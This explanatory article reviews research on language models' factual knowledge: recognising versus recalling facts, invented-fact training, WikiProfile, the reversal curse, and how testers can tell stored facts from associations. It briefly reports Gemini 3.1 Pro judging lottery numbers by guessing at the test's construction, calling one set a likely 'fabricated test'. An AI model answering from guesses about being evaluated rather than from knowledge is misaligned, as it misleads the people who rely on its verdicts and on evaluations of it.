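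Several assumptions limit what a tester can conclude from this result. The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors, though Kalai and colleagues expect real text to lead to higher error rates. It also assumes that the wrong candidates are random, and plausible ones would be harder to reject. Finally, the bound is weak when δ is large. δ should be small for base models, by much the same argument that Nakkiran and colleagues use to explain why those models are calibrated, but it may not stay small after post-training. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ.

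The theorem's most important limit is that its classifier judges a candidate only by whether the model's probability of producing it passes a threshold. When the model is asked whether the candidate is correct, its yes or no may follow that probability only loosely. In the *RankAlign* experiments, the correlation between the two on trivia was 0.19. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model's verdicts will be better than its answers, and only experiments can show whether they are.

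*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, gave a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, which the newer theorem extends. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. So how often a fact appears in the training text should matter a great deal, and an experimenter can control that by inventing the facts.

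### Invented facts in three phases of training

Davidson and colleagues wrote 150 invented facts about subjects such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They expressed each fact in ten differently worded sentences and trained eight models on them: a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The training data contained only statements. After training, the researchers asked the models open and validation questions, and the models reasoned before replying. To offset answer bias, the researchers asked both whether a candidate was correct and whether it was incorrect.

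All eight models could verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, their verdicts were well above chance while their open answers were almost never right. This gap then shrank as the models trained on the same sentences again, although nobody trained their answers and verdicts to agree. Larger models closed it faster, and the smallest Phi-4 never closed it. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

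The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply. The accuracy of their verdicts fell more slowly and levelled off at a much higher level, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts beforehand.

**Learning a new answer.** Finally, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. The models' open answers switched cleanly to the new version, but in their verdicts the models accepted both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state, and in the terms used earlier the fact would be mixed. They attribute it to the lack of any training sentence stating that the old answer had become false. Real updates often lack such a statement too. For example, reporters who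 write that a country has a new president rarely add that the previous one no longer holds the office.

A tester who checks an update with an open question, or shows the model only the new answer, would miss this. To catch it, the tester has to include the old answer among the candidates. The old and new answers also have to be incompatible, which isn't true for some relations. A disease can have two cures, for example, so a model that accepts both hasn't necessarily contradicted itself.

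A less flattering explanation for verdicts coming first is that the model has learned only that two names go together. A model trained on sentences containing both "Hoibalbali" and "Blue Striped Axzazari" may accept the pairing without having learned which one cures the other. Davidson and colleagues did check for loose associations by offering Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria, and the models' accuracy on such questions stayed close to what it had been before training. But a model can reject that answer using what it learned about malaria before this training. A harder distractor would pair Hoibalbali with a different invented disease from the same training set, so that both names were familiar and only the pairing was wrong. The researchers avoided such pairs because nothing defined whether an invented drug also cured other invented diseases. A sentence in the training text saying that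 each disease has only one cure would have settled this.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Researchers outside AI companies can't control what leading models are trained on, so to test GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 (both since superseded), Davidson and colleagues relied on the fact that people write more about some things than others. They asked about S&P 500 share index closing values, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The wrong candidates were close to the correct answers, with index values off by up to 2%, scores off by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers changed.

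The results followed the same sequence as those for the invented facts. For old and little-reported events, models could neither answer nor verify. For better-covered events, they verified better than they answered, and for recent and well-covered ones they did both well. They never fully reached this last stage for lottery numbers from any year. An earlier comparison, which used real questions that people had typed into a search engine, found no gap between answering and verifying for Qwen 2. Davidson and colleagues think the same sequence may explain this, since the model had probably seen those facts often enough to do both.

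Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of them, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to confirm their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the right one alone is accepted in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of cases. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

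| The model accepts | If the verdicts are independent | Range without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right score | 70.4% | 68–80% |
| Only the wrong score | 2.4% | 0–12% |
| Both | 9.6% | 0–12% |
| Neither | 17.6% | 8–20% |

Independence means that, for a given game, accepting the right score makes the model neither more nor less likely to accept the wrong one. That is unlikely to be exactly true. For example, if GPT 5.4 judges perfectly on the half of the games it can answer, it must accept 60% of right scores and 24% of wrong ones on the other half to match the overall rates. Even if its verdicts were independent within each half, it would then accept only the wrong score in 4.8% of disputes, twice the figure in the table. The 70% figure for accepting only the right score is much safer, since no dependence could take it below 68%.

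In these games, the models do seem to recognise more than they can recall. H − F is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68, compared with 0.50 for open answers. The averages over all three datasets look different. In the next table, the arrows show how the results changed when the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort from low to medium, and the last column is for low effort.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | H − F |
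|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% → 90% | 36% → 39% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% → 91% | 46% → 57% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% → 69% | 71% → 83% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% → 86% | 17% → 16% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% → 90% | 25% → 23% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% | 78% → 63% | 44% → 37% | 34% |

Davidson and colleagues report a gap of 28 percentage points for GPT 5.4, whose verdicts were 73% accurate and whose answers were 45% accurate. But a model that recognised only the facts it could produce, and guessed on everything else, would have scored about the same. Corrected for guessing, the average gap at low effort is between −5 and 2 points for every model except Nano. Recognition must still be better than production on some facts, as in the games from 2013, but the reverse is evidently true for other years or datasets. Part of the reason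 may be that some wrong share prices were within 2% of the right one, so a model that could produce the right price might still accept a wrong one.

The same correction also affects the results for distillation. Davidson and colleagues find that distilled models have a wider gap, and GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest in its family at 39 points. However, its verdicts were only 39% accurate, which is worse than always saying yes. In the Gemini family, distillation clearly increases the tendency to say yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted right candidates about as often as it rejected wrong ones, but Flash accepted right candidates at a rate 14 points higher than it rejected wrong ones, and for Flash Lite the difference was 22 points. For the GPT models, it was 18 to 20 points at every size.

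More reasoning barely changed the share of open questions answered correctly. It made all three GPT models more biased towards answering yes, but made little difference to the Gemini models except Flash Lite, where it removed the bias. Davidson and colleagues conclude that reasoning effort has no meaningful effect on how useful the verdicts are overall. That seems too pessimistic for GPT 5.4 Mini. Its accuracy rose only from 63% to 67%, but its d′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.2 (a rough figure, since it pools three datasets). The model got better at telling the candidates apart, but its stronger bias towards yes kept most of that improvement from showing in its accuracy.

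Several models declined open questions, especially about the lottery, so some of what looks like failed recall is refusal. None declined a validation question, which they could answer without recalling the fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002 on the grounds that statements in such prompts often match the dataset they come from, and called another specific set a likely "fabricated test", in both cases without remembering the draw.

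Checking answers with a second model gives limited protection against accepting wrong ones. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong score for 17% of the games, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

The researchers also looked for the multi-verse state outside the laboratory, using the weekly American song chart. They asked models whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. The wrong songs were either random ones from the top ten or ones that had held the same position a few weeks earlier or later. Models found the second kind harder to reject. The odds of a correct rejection were about 0.58 times those for a random song with GPT 5.4, and about 0.63 times with Gemini 3 Flash. The effect was strongest for songs from the weeks immediately before and after.

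If the model kept old answers after an update, that could explain the errors from earlier weeks, but not those from later weeks, whose songs had not yet reached the position. Gemini's errors were split roughly evenly between earlier and later weeks, while GPT 5.4's were more often from earlier ones. A simpler explanation, at least for Gemini, is that the model knows roughly which songs were high in the chart around that time, but not in which exact week.

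### Facts that models have stored but do not recall

Unlike Davidson and colleagues, who varied how often a model encounters a fact, Calderon and colleagues varied how much a question resembles the text in which the model probably encountered it. They tested 13 models, with and without reasoning, on their benchmark, WikiProfile, which has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two tasks test whether a model has *encoded* the fact (stored it in some form). In one, the model is given the Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it is given the passage followed by a question. Four more questions test whether the model *knows* the fact. Two ask for the bassist, and two reverse the question and ask for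 the band. Another four are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

Each model answered every question eight times. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were right on *either* of the first two tasks. It counts as known if more than half were right on *all* of the four questions. Encoding is always measured without reasoning, so that a model can't work out what it hasn't stored. The combinations give five profiles:

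| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

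Gemini 3 Pro had therefore encoded 98% of the facts but knew only 72% without reasoning. For GPT-5, the figures were 95% and 62%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail, it is mostly because they can't retrieve facts they have stored.

Part of the gap between 98% encoded and 72% known comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two passage tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test of either kind, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and all of four only 66% of the time. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the questions are no harder than the passages for this imaginary model. Real passes and failures tend to go together for the same fact, so the true effect of the definitions must be smaller.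 Calderon and colleagues chose the contrast deliberately, because one success shows that a fact is stored, while knowing it should not depend on the wording. But the gap doesn't measure how much harder recall is.

Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. The share encoded was therefore 5 points lower for obscure facts, while the share recalled was 21 points lower. This resembles what happened when the models went on to learn something else after the invented facts, and their recall of those facts fell without a matching fall in how many were encoded.

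Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but didn't know directly, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't encoded. These are single facts with nothing to deduce, so the reasoning probably works as a reminder, with the model writing down related things until the answer becomes likely. The reasoning models also became more consistent across the eight attempts, which is evidence against the rival explanation that reasoning makes replies more varied and so gives a model more chances to hit on the answer. That explanation fits the Gemma models better, because they were only instructed to think step by step and became less consistent.

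### Reversed questions

The most direct evidence that a model can recognise a fact without recalling it comes from reversing the question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The effect is milder in WikiProfile, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed that order. With reasoning, the difference shrank from 9 points to 2.

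When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included facts the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. They infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

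An older experiment suggests a different mechanism. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others put the description first ("The composer of… is called Uriah Hawthorne"). The results below are for Llama 3 8B. Scores on open questions are the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the reply. On multiple-choice questions, guessing would score 25%.

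| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The second row shows the familiar case, in which the model almost never produced the name but usually picked it from a list. The last row shows the opposite, a fact the model could produce but could barely recognise.

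Lin and colleagues explain both by what triggers recall. When they asked models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name, even when the question gave only a description. If the training sentences put names before descriptions, the model can recall what it knows about each person on the list and check whether it fits. If they put descriptions first, the names don't trigger that recall. One model attached the description to the wrong name on the list and chose that name. Lin and colleagues also consider whether the models pick the name that appeared most often beside the description. This can't fully explain the results, because names and descriptions appeared together in both kinds of sentence, but only sentences that put the name first led to recognition.

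The inference from WikiProfile is weaker because a list of candidates lets a model turn a reversed question back into a direct one. The model can then recognise the answer even if it has stored the fact in only one direction. A yes/no question such as "Is Love and Money the band that Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again?" has the same effect because it supplies both names.

Newer work supports the view that models store the two directions of a fact separately. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled training data to separate the effect of text order from that of the relation's meaning. The reversal failures came from the order, not from difficulty with inverse relations such as parent and child, and they almost vanished when the training data contained both orders. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and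 Chaudhry, 2026) examined training methods that reduce the problem by hiding words and having the model restore them. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the missing name during training. Even then, the models' internal states looked more like two separate entries than one fact readable in either direction.

### A stored fact, an association or an elimination

The sorting rule described earlier labels a fact known on the strength of verdicts alone. WikiProfile's "known" is much stricter, since the model has to produce the answer in both directions. A fact that passes the first test and fails the second may be stored but hard to reach. It may also rest on a loose association, or on the model having ruled out everything else. Each of these predicts something different:

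| What lies behind the yes | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A stored fact | Let the model finish a passage that leads up to the fact | It produces the answer |
| A loose association | Offer a wrong candidate with equally close ties to the subject | It often accepts that one too |
| Elimination | Replace the right answer with a wrong one that the model can't rule out | It accepts the replacement about as often |

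Passing the passage test is the strongest evidence that a model has stored a fact, because the answer doesn't appear in the prompt. The test works best when the passage leaves the answer hard to guess, and Calderon and colleagues selected their facts accordingly. A tester can also ask the open question with reasoning switched on, but a model that succeeds may have inferred the answer. Failing both tests proves less than passing them, since the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded text.

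To detect when a model is relying on association, the tester needs distractors that share the association. WikiProfile has good examples, such as the options for Love and Money's bassist, which include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were also founding members of the band. A model that has only linked certain names with the band should be as likely to choose them as the correct answer, Bobby Paterson. It could reject a bassist from an unrelated group without knowing who played what. Songs from neighbouring weeks of the chart similarly test for associations with dates.

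Elimination mainly inflates scores when the model chooses from a list. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time, twice the rate of chance, without remembering the answer. To check for this, the tester can replace the right answer with an unfamiliar wrong one. If the model still chooses the replacement half the time, its original success was weak evidence that it knew the answer. Both versions of the list should include "none of these", although models tend to underuse it.

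Validation questions that show one candidate at a time avoid most of this, but a model can still accept a candidate because it finds no reason to reject it. Questions with invented names can test for this. If a model accepts "Is Martin Vellacott the bassist who helped form Love and Money?" as readily as the same question with the real bassist's name, it is not recognising the real bassist.

A model can fail every recognition test for a fact and still be able to produce it. Llama 3 8B could name the celebrities in the last row of Lin and colleagues' results when asked, but would have seemed not to know them if tested only with options. Before labelling a fact unknown, a tester should therefore also ask the open question in both directions.
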